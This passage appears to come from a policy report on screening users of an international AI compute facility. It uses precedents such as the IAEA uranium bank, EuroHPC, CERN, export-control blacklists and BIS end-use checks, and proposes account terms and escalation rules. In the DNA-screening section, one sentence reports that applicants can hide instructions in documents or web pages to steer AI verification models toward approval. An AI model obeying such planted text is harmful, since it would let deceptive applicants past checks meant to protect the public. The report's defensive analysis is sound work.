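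Some states may distrust the process even if the rules are clear. NTI argues that known criteria and a neutral decision-maker assure supply, but it concedes that states the IAEA has criticised, such as Iran, may not regard the Director General as neutral. There is no disputed case to learn from. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reported that, according to the plant, nobody had requested uranium since the bank opened in 2019.

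A separate Russian reserve relies on its host to act after the IAEA decides who qualifies, and this weakness matters more for compute. The IAEA described how the Director General would check a state's request and then ask Russia to deliver the uranium. If a compute facility's chips were in one member's territory, that member could stop service to an approved applicant by doing nothing.

### Europe's shared supercomputers

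The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which buys supercomputers for the EU and its partners, has to share out machines that are in daily demand. It has announced Albania as its 36th participating state and now plans "AI gigafactories", which would start with at least 25,000 H100-equivalent chips. Their legal basis, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), divides computing time among the EU and the participating states in proportion to what each pays.

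Users qualify for the EU's own share if they live or are based in a member state or in a country associated with one of three EU funding programmes. The ADR Association (2025) describes a similar test for companies that use EuroHPC's existing AI Factories. The European Commission's *Japan officially joins Horizon Europe* announced that Japan had become the 23rd country associated with Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. This appears to open the gigafactories to users in Japan. The association was agreed between governments, without anyone examining Japanese laboratories.

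The regulation treats foreign ownership separately, through cooperation agreements with countries outside the EU. These agreements would determine whether companies controlled from those countries may use a gigafactory. A Korean-owned firm's access might therefore depend on what the South Korean government had negotiated as well as on the firm's own conduct. This approach is quick to apply and gives governments a reason to cooperate, but a harmless company that is excluded can only lobby for a change.

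Harder cases go to a public governance body made up of the European Commission and the states that fund the gigafactory. This body must approve in advance any access agreement with an entity from outside the EU that "might raise concerns" about the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security. The Council of the European Union sets no standard of proof for a concern. Governments that broadly agree about whom they fear may manage without one, but if a facility's members included rivals, each rival could have concerns about the other's entire technology industry.

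EuroHPC JU (2026) is stricter about resellers. Its tender documents let a large cloud company rent part of a gigafactory and run it with some independence, free of the usual rules on data and control, but the operator must still screen that part's final users. The public governance body will monitor what kinds of users get in and how the operator screens them, and may suggest further measures.

None of this has been tested on a real applicant yet. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), bids for the larger gigafactories closed on 3 December 2026, and bids for the medium-sized ones are due by 4 February 2027.

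### CERN, ICAIN and scientists whose states are outside

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is governed by a Council in which each member state has one vote. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Council suspended Russia's observer status and announced that it intended to let CERN's cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus lapse. It confirmed the decision in December 2023. The agreement with Belarus ended in June 2024 and the one with Russia that November.

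The invasion and Belarus's support for it were public facts, so the Council didn't have to find that any institute had misused its work at CERN. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost access because of where they worked, while Russian citizens employed by institutes elsewhere could stay. CERN also kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow, because it is an international organisation, although Russia is its host and dominant member. Ukraine objected to this exception. A facility that excluded a state would have to decide in advance what to do about international bodies on that state's territory.

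Waiting for the agreements to expire gave experiments more than two years to replace people and equipment. A compute facility could likewise sign fixed-term agreements with states, so that it doesn't need an emergency to end one. The delay carried little risk for CERN, because neither Russia nor Belarus was a member and CERN publishes its research and does no military work. A compute facility might face a harder decision, because an aggressor with an account might be training a model useful to its army. The facility would want to be able to suspend the account within hours.

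The Swiss foreign ministry and the technical universities in Zurich and Lausanne launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) in January 2024 with partners including Data Science Africa, a network of African researchers, and the Finnish centre that hosts the LUMI supercomputer. ICAIN aims to give researchers in poorer countries access to computing for projects of public benefit. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* that such help matters because even an openly licensed model can be out of reach for people without the computing, data and expertise to run it.

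ICAIN's partners choose projects mainly on the basis of the research proposal and the people behind it, so a good scientist can be selected even if her government hasn't joined. That would be valuable at a facility whose members had excluded a state, or where a poor state couldn't afford to join. But a selection panel that judges whether a crop model would help farmers isn't equipped to find a hidden military partner, so the facility would still have to run its own checks.

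| Precedent | Who decides | Main evidence | Effect on individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium bank | The Director General, under criteria the Board approved | Inspectors' conclusions and the state's safeguards agreement | None directly, because only states apply |
| EuroHPC gigafactories | The Governing Board sets terms for the EU's share; funders approve sensitive foreign access | Location, association agreements, foreign control | A user may qualify or fail because of an agreement between governments |
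| CERN | A council of member states | A state's public conduct | Scientists at the state's institutes lose access |
| ICAIN | The network's partners | The research proposal and team | A researcher can take part whatever her government has joined |

The uranium bank is the best model for a state's own requests, because inspectors judge compliance by answering a defined question. CERN's method suits the rarer decision to end a relationship with a whole state. ICAIN's approach could protect some of the scientists affected by that decision.

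### Lists that change with trade talks

Once a state is admitted, some of the companies and institutes it sends will be on somebody's blacklist. UN Security Council sanctions have the widest legitimacy, because the UN Charter obliges all member states to carry them out. But most of those listed are armed groups, or people and firms tied to the North Korean and Iranian weapons programmes. A company that builds AI for the American, Chinese or Russian army won't be listed, because any of those states can veto the listing.

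A few entries on the UN sanctions list would matter to a compute facility. In 2010 the Security Council listed Malek Ashtar University, which belongs to Iran's defence ministry. The 2015 nuclear deal phased out the UN sanctions on Iran, and they returned in September 2025. Russia and China deny that they are back in force, so the facility's members could disagree about who is on the list even if they used only the UN's.

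The US Entity List is far more useful for finding AI companies with military customers, and it names well over a thousand Chinese parties. A committee of US government departments can add a name by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote. To add a party, the committee needs specific facts that give reasonable cause to believe the party acts against US national security or foreign policy. A company can meet that test without breaking any international rule.

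China has comparable tools. Its export control list bars Chinese exporters from sending listed parties dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its unreliable entity list can bar foreign companies from trading with China or making new investments there.

Both governments extended suspensions of some of these controls on 9 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule, the ownership test for Entity List restrictions, to 10 January 2027. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that China would suspend those controls, imposed in April 2025, for another two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reported the same extension for some companies on the unreliable entity list, to which China had added 11 American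 companies in April 2025.

China's commerce ministry attributed both of its decisions to the eighth round of trade talks with the United States. The American notice gives no reason for the extension, though the original suspension was a concession in the same negotiations. Neither government suggested that the companies had changed their behaviour. Despite the suspensions, BIS took no name off the Entity List, and Chinese exporters who want to deal with the 16 American entities must still apply to the ministry, which licenses those that meet its requirements.

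A facility that copied these lists would have trouble with any job longer than a few weeks. For example, a majority-owned subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese group might begin a 90-day training run on 1 December 2026. Under the American rules, it would be eligible on the first day and, unless negotiators agreed to another extension, restricted about six weeks later, even though the officer's file on it had not changed.

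Members may not be free to choose which lists count, however. If the facility used American chips and served Chinese companies above the threshold in BIS's November rule on remote access, its suppliers would need American licences. The United States could then enforce its own list by withholding chips, regardless of the admissions rules. The treaty would have to include a standing licence or exemption for the facility, and the United States would probably want something in return.

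### Four ways to choose

Members could adopt only the UN list, apply every list that any member keeps, vote on a common list, or have the facility's staff make their own findings of fact. The table gives the case for each option as different members might see it, and the main reservation about it. In the table, the supplier is a state that controls most of the chips, and the rival is a power whose companies the supplier has blacklisted.

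| Design | Large supplier state | Rival power | Small member |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN list only | Cheap and hard for others to contest, but misses most of the companies it worries about | Its companies keep their access, and a permanent Council seat lets it block new names | It already has to apply these sanctions, and takes no side in others' disputes |
| All members' lists together | Its full list applies, but so does its rival's | It can answer each exclusion with one of its own, though it starts with more companies shut out | It can exclude a threat without persuading anyone, but its companies may suffer in other states' quarrels |
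| List adopted by vote | Allies can give its concerns wider authority, if it has enough of them | It can bargain over each name, but may lose | Its vote is worth something, and larger states will press it to use it their way |
| Findings of fact | A finding that rivals accept is harder to dismiss as protectionism, but it may have to reveal intelligence | It can see and answer the case against its companies | It gets reasons and an appeal without needing powerful friends |

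Combining all the lists gives every member a veto over every applicant. A government could shut out a foreign competitor of its national champion by adding the company to a domestic list, and that company's government could respond in kind the same day. China's and America's lists already include enough of each other's companies to exclude much of the industry the facility would exist to serve.

With a common list, the result depends on the majority required. If a facility has 30 members and needs two-thirds of them, or 20 votes, to list a company, any 11 states can block a listing. If the supplier and the rival can each count on 11 votes including their own, neither can list the other's companies, and the common list will contain little beyond what the UN would have agreed to. Under a simple majority, whichever side reaches 16 votes can exclude the other's companies. Members could instead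 require support from both sides, but that would again give each side a veto.

Findings of fact avoid much of this because they are narrower. Two governments may never agree that a company "threatens national security", but they are more likely to agree that it gave a model to an army laboratory in March after promising not to, since there may be a contract, a transfer record or a witness. The applicant can also reply to that charge.

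A supplier state's objection is serious, though, because its best evidence may come from an intercepted message or an agent, and it won't show either to an office that includes its rival's officials. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with this by treating governments' intelligence as a lead and looking for their own confirmation. Iran still called some of the intelligence forged. Findings are also slow: the US government took about two years from opening its investigation of Megaspeed to listing the company, with far stronger powers than a facility would have.

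The facility should probably treat the UN list as binding and base every other exclusion on its own findings. If an applicant appeared on a member's list, the officer would have to open an enquiry and ask that member for the facts behind the listing. She could limit the applicant to a small allotment of compute for up to 60 days. If the listing government produced nothing that another member's officer could check, and she found nothing herself, the full application would go ahead. If a government suspended a listing after trade talks, she would keep any facts she had confirmed.

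A large supplier might reject this, and its chips would give it the power to do so. As one concession, the facility could allow each member a fixed number of security objections a year, each of which would pause a named applicant's access. Members could still exclude applicants for political reasons, but a government with only five objections would have to save them for the companies it really fears. The facility should publish how many each member has used.

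### Letting states vet their own applicants

A facility with members on every continent may not have the staff to check every university in every language. It could give each state a share of the compute and let a national sponsor, such as a research council, decide who gets it. EuroHPC JU plans something like this, and has told member states that it is up to them how they manage, allocate and use their share of a gigafactory's compute.

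The Dutch Research Council already evaluates large requests for time on the national supercomputer, Snellius, while SURF, the cooperative that runs it, handles small ones (Lane, Mittal and Torres-Knoop, *Allocating Access to Quantum Computing*, 2026). National bodies like these can phone a university's research office in its own language and often know the applicants from earlier grants, so they could spot a fake laboratory faster than an officer abroad.

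But a sponsor is a poor judge of its own government. An army that wants compute hours under a university's name can pressure a research council funded by the same treasury. The sponsor may also refuse people it should admit, such as a scientist who has criticised the president. Sponsorship would also bring national blacklists back in. Lane and colleagues observe that a computing centre's access policy comes to include export controls, national research priorities and suppliers' terms. An American sponsor would apply the Entity List to its applicants even if the treaty's drafters had carefully left it out.

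The facility should set minimum checks and keep some decisions for itself. A sponsor could handle starter and light requests alone and prepare the files for standard ones. The facility would decide all enhanced requests and any from a government agency, since no state should vet its own ministries. An applicant refused by its sponsor could apply directly to the facility, perhaps for hours from a small reserve that no state controls.

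Auditors could then repeat the sponsor's work on a random sample. Suppose a sponsor approves 1,000 applicants in a year, 20 of them wrongly, and the auditors re-examine 100 of the files. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent.

If the auditors recognise only half of the bad files they see, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 64 percent. The audit is still a decent test of a careless sponsor, but it is a weak test of a dishonest one that has slipped in only three fronts, because the same auditors would have about a 14 percent chance of finding any of them. They should therefore also examine every account that uses unusually many hours and every approval the sponsor made in a hurry.

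The auditors need to see refusals as well as approvals. If a sponsor rejects 4 percent of applicants overall but 40 percent of those from one region, it may have found a real problem there, or it may be punishing a minority. The auditors could also submit invented applicants, with the knowledge of one or two senior officials in the sponsoring state, to test whether the sponsor contacts the university each applicant names. If the sponsor approved a laboratory that does not exist, both it and the facility would learn that its checks were inadequate.

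For gigafactories, the Council of the European Union requires an audit report and usage data by 31 January each year, but only for the EU's share of computing time. Each participating state's agreement sets the reporting and audit terms for its own share. An international facility should put the same terms in every agreement, including the right to see original files, because a state that negotiated weaker terms would attract the applicants with the most to hide.

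When a sponsor fails an audit, the facility could take over the vetting, charge the state for it and hand the work back after a clean year. Cutting off the whole country would punish its honest researchers. A small state with three applicants a year might prefer to have the facility do its vetting from the start, or share a sponsor with its neighbours.

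## Checking end use before and after admission

Auditors who re-examine a sponsor's files can learn whether it admitted the right applicants, but not what those applicants did with their compute. Export-control agencies have long had the same problem with exported goods. They ask the buyer to sign a statement about the end use, sometimes visit the buyer before approving the sale, and later send an officer to check that the goods are where they should be. The American system is the best documented, partly because government auditors have repeatedly found faults in it.

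### The buyer's signed statement

In an end-user statement, the buyer says who will use the goods and for what. *§ 748.11 Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), covers certain major military equipment going anywhere except China. The official who signs must know the facts personally, have authority to bind the buyer and control what happens to the goods, and can't delegate the signature to an agent or a junior employee. If the facts or the buyer's intentions change, the buyer must promptly send a new statement.

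These conditions make the promise harder to disown, because the head of the division that runs the servers would struggle to claim ignorance of where they were going, whereas a purchasing clerk might truly not have known.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 748.10 People's Republic of China (PRC) End-User Statement*, the Chinese importer gets a signed and sealed statement from China's Ministry of Commerce that names the end user and end use. Exporters need one for any computer that requires a licence, whatever its price, but for most other licensed goods only above $50,000. They may not split an order to avoid the requirement. A ministry's seal is harder to fake than a company's letterhead, but it doesn't show how carefully the ministry checked the buyer.

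### Visits before and after shipment

BIS makes two kinds of end-use check. In a pre-licence check, an officer visits the buyer before BIS decides on the licence, to find out whether the company is real and has a believable use for the goods. In a post-shipment verification, an officer goes to see the goods. BIS can do this even if the shipment needed no licence, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*.

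The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes how the bureau (BIS) checks end use, based on checks related to Russia and Belarus. A specialist searches shipping and licensing records for risky transactions, and BIS notifies the foreign government or the company. An officer then visits the company and recommends one of three ratings, which a supervisor confirms or changes. "Favourable" means the buyer is keeping to the rules, and "unfavourable" means there are signs of misuse or diversion. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't finish the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or wasn't at its address.

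Companies rated unfavourable or unverified go on an internal watch list, so that their future licence applications get a closer look. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) should also open an investigative lead on a company rated unfavourable. It may put an unverified company on the public Unverified List, which is milder than the Entity List. According to BIS's *Unverified List* summary, listed companies can still buy American goods, but exporters can't use licence exceptions for them and must report every shipment. If a shipment needs no licence, the company must first sign a statement. BIS specifies that the company must agree in this statement to cooperate with checks on any transaction from the past five years and to hand over its records.

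The two public lists differ on blame. According to a Federal Register (2013) notice, a company can go on the Entity List for preventing a check, by refusing access or giving false information. The Unverified List is for companies that BIS couldn't confirm were genuine, sometimes through no fault of their own. It includes companies in friendly countries as well as rival ones. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 18 Entities Added to Unverified List* reports that the additions of April 2025 included six in Finland and five in China. China has a similar list, and in February 2026 it added 20 Japanese entities because it couldn't verify their end users and end uses, according to Thomson Reuters' *China updates export control list including 20 Japanese entities* (2026).

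### How many checks there are and what they find

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 of them took place before shipment. BIS handles about 30,500 licence applications a year, so it makes roughly one pre-shipment check for every 560 applications. In practice, the American system relies mainly on paperwork to vet buyers before a sale and makes most of its visits afterwards.

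Officers posted abroad made about 88 percent of the checks. A draft amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) says BIS had only 11 export control officers overseas as of 2025, which works out at nearly 150 checks each, or about three a week. Kessler (2026), who runs BIS, told Congress in July in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the agency had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65, though his figure may include staff other than export control officers. Officers overseas will have more to do because the November rule on remote access also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026).

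The inspector general's figures for Russia and Belarus cover 676 checks in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years. Supervisors rated 38 of them unfavourable (6 percent) and 94 unverified (14 percent). The bureau's annual summary of its checks doesn't break them down by result.

The State Department checks military exports through a separate programme, Blue Lantern. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a law firm's summary of the department's report, reports that the programme began more than 390 checks in 82 countries in fiscal 2025 and closed more than 350, of which 27 percent were unfavourable. Blue Lantern counts a refusal to cooperate as unfavourable, whereas BIS would usually call it unverified, so the fairer comparison is with BIS's combined 20 percent rather than its 6 percent. Both agencies choose which transactions to check largely by risk,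 so neither figure estimates how much of all trade is diverted.

The reasons cases failed Blue Lantern checks are more useful to a compute facility than the program's totals. Officials cited refusal to cooperate in 55 cases, bad information about the foreign party in 29, and doubt that the party existed in 9. They couldn't confirm the order or the delivery in 20 cases, and found storage insecure in 5. Roughly four-fifths of these findings were about the buyer rather than the goods, and most of them could also apply to a customer who only rents computing time.

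BIS argues that its 20 percent figure shows the checks work. The auditors reply that BIS has no consistent way of choosing which checks to make. One specialist looked at transactions up to 12 months old, another went back five years, and most of those interviewed didn't know of the official targeting guidelines or didn't use them. BIS also rejected a recommendation to work out how many checks it needs, saying staff might rush visits to reach a target.

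BIS did worse at following up on visits than at conducting them. Only eight of the 94 unverified checks led to a place on the Unverified List. One company ignored the request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where its goods had supposedly gone. The officer recommended listing the company, but BIS did not do so. BIS took up to 706 days to put some companies on the watch list.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found similar neglect in China and Hong Kong. Of 642 post-shipment checks approved over five years, 99 were still open, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. Managers learned this from the auditors because their case system can't send reminders. In fiscal 2024, BIS selected only 174 of about 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for checks, or about one in 10,000.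 The bureau can reasonably object to that kind of comparison because it has no authority over most American exports, and goods such as soya beans don't need inspection.

GAO, the audit agency that works for Congress, also found that trade-promotion staff carry out some of the checks on firearms exports, and that without guidance from BIS there is no assurance that these staff are qualified or impartial. A facility that asked its member states' embassies to visit applicants would run the same risk.

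### China's permission

American officers can't inspect a company in China unless the Chinese government lets them. The Ministry of Commerce therefore both vouches for the buyer and controls whether anyone can check. The two governments agreed on procedures for these checks in April 2004, after years of American complaints about poor cooperation, according to FreightWaves' *China to ease stance on U.S. export end-use checks*.

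The agreement didn't hold. A BIS official later testified that before October 2022 China had allowed no checks for more than two years, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024) reports. (The inspector general counts between 62 and 84 checks a year in that period, probably because its figures include Hong Kong.)

On 7 October 2022 BIS set deadlines for its end-use checks. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* explains that BIS adds a company to the Unverified List if the check isn't completed within 60 days. If the host government caused the delay and another 60 days pass without a check, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List. BIS added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List on the day it announced the deadlines. Over the following year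 it completed more than 130 checks in China. China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions during that year, so the policy may not account for all of the very large increase.

The policy punishes a company for something its government does, and that seems to be why it works, since the company has a strong reason to lobby its ministry. It also depends on the threat of punishment being believable. BIS added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and late June 2026, the longest gap since 2008, according to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026). When members of Congress asked in February whether China was stalling again, the head of export enforcement said he had "not yet seen evidence" of long delays, according to Lokmat Times' *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push* (2026).

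A facility could put pressure on the government rather than the applicant. Its treaty could require members to allow visits within, say, 30 days, and reduce the national allotment of any member that doesn't. In the meantime, the applicant would stay on a small allowance and could offer to meet the officer in another country. An applicant who refuses a visit deserves harsher treatment than one whose government won't issue the officer a visa.

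### Account records in place of a chip count

Inspectors at Megaspeed's Malaysian site could see servers still in their crates. A remote user receives no hardware to inspect, and the facility already knows where its own chips are. The signed statement can be used for remote compute almost unchanged, and so can the visit to the applicant's offices, where an officer can meet the staff and see whether the project exists.

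The officer could also ask each named user to log in at their own desk with their own security key while she watches, then check those sessions against the facility's log. If a user can't find the key or doesn't know what the team ran last month, someone else may be doing the computing. This check doesn't require her to read any code or data.

Such visits needn't be as rare as BIS's. If the facility had 300 enhanced accounts and 3,000 standard ones, visiting every enhanced user and one in 20 standard users each year would take 450 visits. Three officers could make these visits at the pace of BIS's staff, or six at half that pace.

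The facility's own systems record every session, which gives it evidence between visits that a chip exporter never gets. C4ADS wants companies to treat checking end users as a duty that continues after the sale, but this is difficult when the goods are in somebody else's warehouse.

| Question | A reason to ask | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Who logs in? | One person's key is active in two distant cities within an hour | A private network that disguises the user's location |
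| From where? | Sessions begin to come from a country that isn't on the form | A conference, or a colleague who has moved |
| How much do they use? | The team uses its whole year's hours in the first month | One large training run, as the application described |
| Does anyone resell access? | A new user appears each month, uses exactly 2,000 hours and leaves | A series of short-term contractors |

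The officer should compare each account's activity with its own plan rather than with an average user's activity. A standard account that runs its maximum of 76 H100s can use up 70,000 chip-hours in 38 days, then sit idle for the rest of the year. Activity at three in the morning is weak evidence that an account is shared, because scripts and AI agents submit jobs while their owners sleep. The facility could give automated tools separate credentials, each tied to a named person, so that officers can tell automated activity from a person's own.

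The best evidence of resale may come from outside the logs. If someone advertises the facility's compute hours online, an officer can pose as a customer and see which account the seller offers.

A clean account record is weaker evidence of proper use than a suspicious record is of misuse. As the North Korean cases showed, a user in another country can work through a laptop in the right one. The account history will also look ordinary if a user shares no access, logs in from the right office and then emails the finished model to an army laboratory. Only the statement and the visit cover where the model goes, and a determined liar may get past both.

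### Terms for an admitted user

The terms below adapt American export rules to remote compute. They are an inference, since no facility has written any.

1. The user will use the compute only for the project in its signed statement. It will send a new statement, and wait for approval, before it changes the project or gives the model to anyone the statement doesn't name.
2. Only the people listed in the annex may log in. Each will use their own security key and lend it to nobody. The user will report within two working days when a listed person leaves the project.
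3. The user will not sell, lend or give its compute to anyone else, or run jobs for a party the facility has not approved.
4. The user will give 30 days' notice of any deal that would change its ultimate parent, its beneficial owners or who can direct its work. If it learns of a change too late for that, it will report it within two working days.
5. The user will admit the facility's officers to its offices on two working days' notice, let them meet every listed person, and show them records of staff, funding and model transfers. It will keep those records for five years. Officers will not read code or data on these visits.
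6. The facility may limit or suspend the account if the user breaks these terms, or if an officer can't confirm that it is keeping them. The facility will give written reasons, save any running job and hear an appeal within ten working days.
7. The person who signs knows these facts first-hand, has authority to bind the user and controls how the project uses its compute.

The last term comes from the American end-user statement. The second half of term 5 resembles what BIS asks of companies on the Unverified List, but the facility would ask it of everyone at the start, when agreeing carries no stigma and doesn't burden an honest user. Terms 3 and 4 have a precedent in BIS's validated end-user programme, which lets pre-approved buyers receive some goods without a licence for each shipment. The Code of Federal Regulations restricts those goods to the approved buyer's own use and requires prompt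 reports of "any material or substantive change".

Term 4 would cause the most trouble in practice. Companies negotiate sales in secret, and the law may forbid a publicly listed company from telling outsiders beforehand. The facility could accept sealed notice to a single officer or, where even that is unlawful, notice on the day of the public announcement. Term 5 needs an exception for independent researchers who work at home. They could meet the officer at a partner university.

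### What prompts a fresh check, and what follows

Some re-checks should happen on a fixed date or at random, so that being checked isn't an accusation. An event would prompt the others.

| Trigger | First response | If the user can't resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled or random re-check | Query | Limit |
| Reported change of owner, signatory or model recipient | Query, while approved jobs continue | Limit |
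| Use that doesn't fit the plan, or a new source of payment | Query | Limit |
| A key in two places, or a log-in from an unlisted country | Block that key and call its owner on video | Limit the whole account |
| An unreported owner, or signs of resale | Limit | Suspension |
| The user refuses a visit | Limit | Suspension |
| Strong evidence that a model went to a restricted party | Suspension | Closure |

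A query is a written question with a deadline of perhaps five working days, and the account keeps running. A limit cuts the account to 16 chips, bars new users and holds back outgoing model files, which the facility can do without opening them. Suspension stops all computing and downloads but preserves the work, so an honest user loses time but no results. Closure ends the allotment.

The officer could send a query without anyone else's approval, but should need a colleague from another member state to agree before imposing a limit. A suspension should lapse after three days unless a panel confirms it. As an exception, the officer on duty should immediately block any key that may be stolen.

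The facility couldn't copy BIS's 60-day deadlines because a standard account running at full capacity would use up its yearly allowance before the first deadline. The limit exists to slow the account while the officer investigates.

The officer also needs a deadline for each case, so that it doesn't stay open for years as some of BIS's checks did. GAO found a related problem with American arms transfers. For most known incidents, the State Department can't show that it decided whether they were serious enough to report to Congress. If the facility's officer hasn't recorded a decision by the deadline, the case should go automatically to her supervisor. The facility shouldn't suspend the account by default, because the delay isn't the user's fault.

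### A sale halfway through the year

Suppose a company in Porto designs industrial enzymes and has 60,000 chip-hours for the calendar year, which puts it in the standard tier. On 1 June it gives notice that a foreign chemicals group will buy all its shares on 1 July. By the end of June it has used 28,000 chip-hours and finished one model.

The officer uses June to trace the group's owners. She finds a publicly listed company with no large shareholder, and a subsidiary that makes propellants for its country's army. The group also has its own account with 30,000 hours. After the sale, both accounts will have the same ultimate parent, and their combined 90,000 hours will exceed the standard tier's limit of about 70,000. Both now need enhanced checks.

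The sale goes through on 1 July. The company reported it on time, so the officer lets its approved jobs continue, but she allows no new users and holds back model files until she has a new statement. The Porto director's signature is no longer enough, because he now takes instructions from the group. Someone with authority over the whole group must also sign and accept the old restrictions on the existing model. If the group won't, the facility can refuse it any further hours on either account.

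In mid-July she visits Porto, where the laboratory is busy and most of the team has stayed. The facility's log shows that two of the team's keys have been used to connect from the group's headquarters since the sale. The two scientists who hold them are in the office with their keys and train tickets from a fortnight of meetings, so she considers that question settled.

The group then asks to add six people to the account. Four work in its enzyme research department, and she accepts them once they pass the in-person identity check. She turns down the other two because they work for the propellant subsidiary, which would be a new end user and has to apply in its own name.

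The remaining 32,000 hours should stay with the enzyme project and return to the facility if the group shuts the project down. If unused hours passed to the buyer, a company that the facility had refused could get them by buying an admitted start-up. At US$2 an hour, the 32,000 hours are worth only US$64,000, but a company with no other lawful source of compute might pay much more.

If the company had not reported the sale, the officer might have learned of it in September, when a routine comparison with the Portuguese register showed a new shareholder. She would have limited the account that day and asked for the purchase agreement. A small company whose lawyer had forgotten about term 4 could send the agreement within a day or two. It would get its full capacity back, with a warning on file, once the new owner had passed its checks. If the agreement contained a clause requiring the company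 to hide the sale from the facility, the officer would ask the panel to suspend both accounts.

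## How often vetting fails and what it costs

The officer in Porto had records she could trust and time for a visit. Routine customer checks get far less care, and researchers have posed as customers to measure how often they fail.

### Asking for an anonymous company

The largest tests of vetting concern company-formation agents, firms that set up companies for clients and are supposed to find out who the real owner is. Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 of these agents in 182 countries. The emails came from fictitious consultants who wanted a company for privacy, lower taxes and limited liability, and asked what identity documents the agent needed. Some of the consultants seemed harmless, while others resembled corrupt officials or terrorist financiers.

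The first round took place in 2010–11 and a second in 2020–21. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the two. In each round, around 60 percent of the emails got no answer. The table breaks down the replies, with percentages calculated from the paper's figures.

| Agent's reply | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the business | 27% | 37% |
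| Asked for a certified copy of photo identification | 25% | 14% |
| Asked for an ordinary copy | 26% | 23% |
| Asked for no identification | 22% | 26% |

About half of the agents who replied in the first round asked for photo identification, and 37 percent did in the second round ten years later. On average, a customer had to write to 11 agents in the first round to find one who wanted no identification, and 10 in the second. This small decline may mean nothing because the two pools of agents differed, but a decade of new rules brought no visible improvement. Agents in rich countries did worse than those in offshore tax havens, where a customer needed more than 25 attempts. In the United States, 274 of the 660 replies offered a company without identification.

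Agents also treated alarming customers much like harmless ones. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, found the same at banks. They formed real shell companies with different levels of apparent risk and asked the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. The banks barely distinguished between the companies, and offers of more money made little difference. One explanation the researchers consider is that bank staff follow the same routine for every applicant.

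The 22 and 26 percent figures probably overstate how often a compute facility would skip an identity check. Formation agents compete for fees, unlike the facility's officers, and some agents might still have asked for a passport before filing the papers. The agents' indifference to risk is more worrying, because salaried officers could also fall into it out of habit. A facility might design its tiers carefully and still have officers who ask every applicant the same questions and accept the same answers.

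The experiment also shows how applicants can benefit from shopping around. Suppose national sponsors vet applicants for the facility, and each has a 10 percent chance of skipping a check. A group that sets up companies in five member states has a 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, chance of finding at least one sponsor that skips it. Each shell company costs only a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Sponsors should therefore see one another's pending and refused applications.

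### Tests of firms that sell DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have a problem more like the facility's, because most of their customers are scientists and a few orders could be dangerous. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reviews two well-known tests of such companies. In 2006, a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to order a short fragment of smallpox DNA. In 2024, researchers reported that 36 of 38 companies were willing to fill test orders related to the 1918 influenza virus.

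The industry's main consortium called the second test misleading. It said the companies knew the orders came from prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and that its members had screened both the customer and the order correctly. If so, the test is little evidence of how an unknown buyer would have fared. The test is still a warning for a facility that relies on universities' reputations, because a dishonest member of a famous laboratory would get the same trust.

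*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy on 41 profiles based on real researchers. Two experts checked each customer's employer, email domain and possible sanctions, and looked for relevant past work. They correctly decided whether to raise a concern 89.0 percent of the time. The best AI set-up scored 90.2 percent, a difference far too small to matter with 41 profiles. All five models tested date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

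None of those customers was trying to deceive anyone. In a separate trial, eight of ten AI set-ups cleared an invented company whose web address closely resembled that of a genuine Belgian firm, because they relied on accurate information about the real firm. Acelas and colleagues also warn that text in a web page or an applicant's document can contain instructions that steer the model towards approval. Applicants to an AI facility would be unusually good at this, so an officer should confirm the decisive facts from a source the applicant doesn't control.

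### Names that match too often or not at all

A name search can flag the wrong person or miss someone who is on the list. Hundreds of thousands of people are called Zhang Wei, and several different Chinese names look identical in Latin letters, so one Zhang Wei on the list could produce false alarms for years. An Arabic name may have a dozen Latin spellings, and the applicant's passport may use one that isn't on the list.

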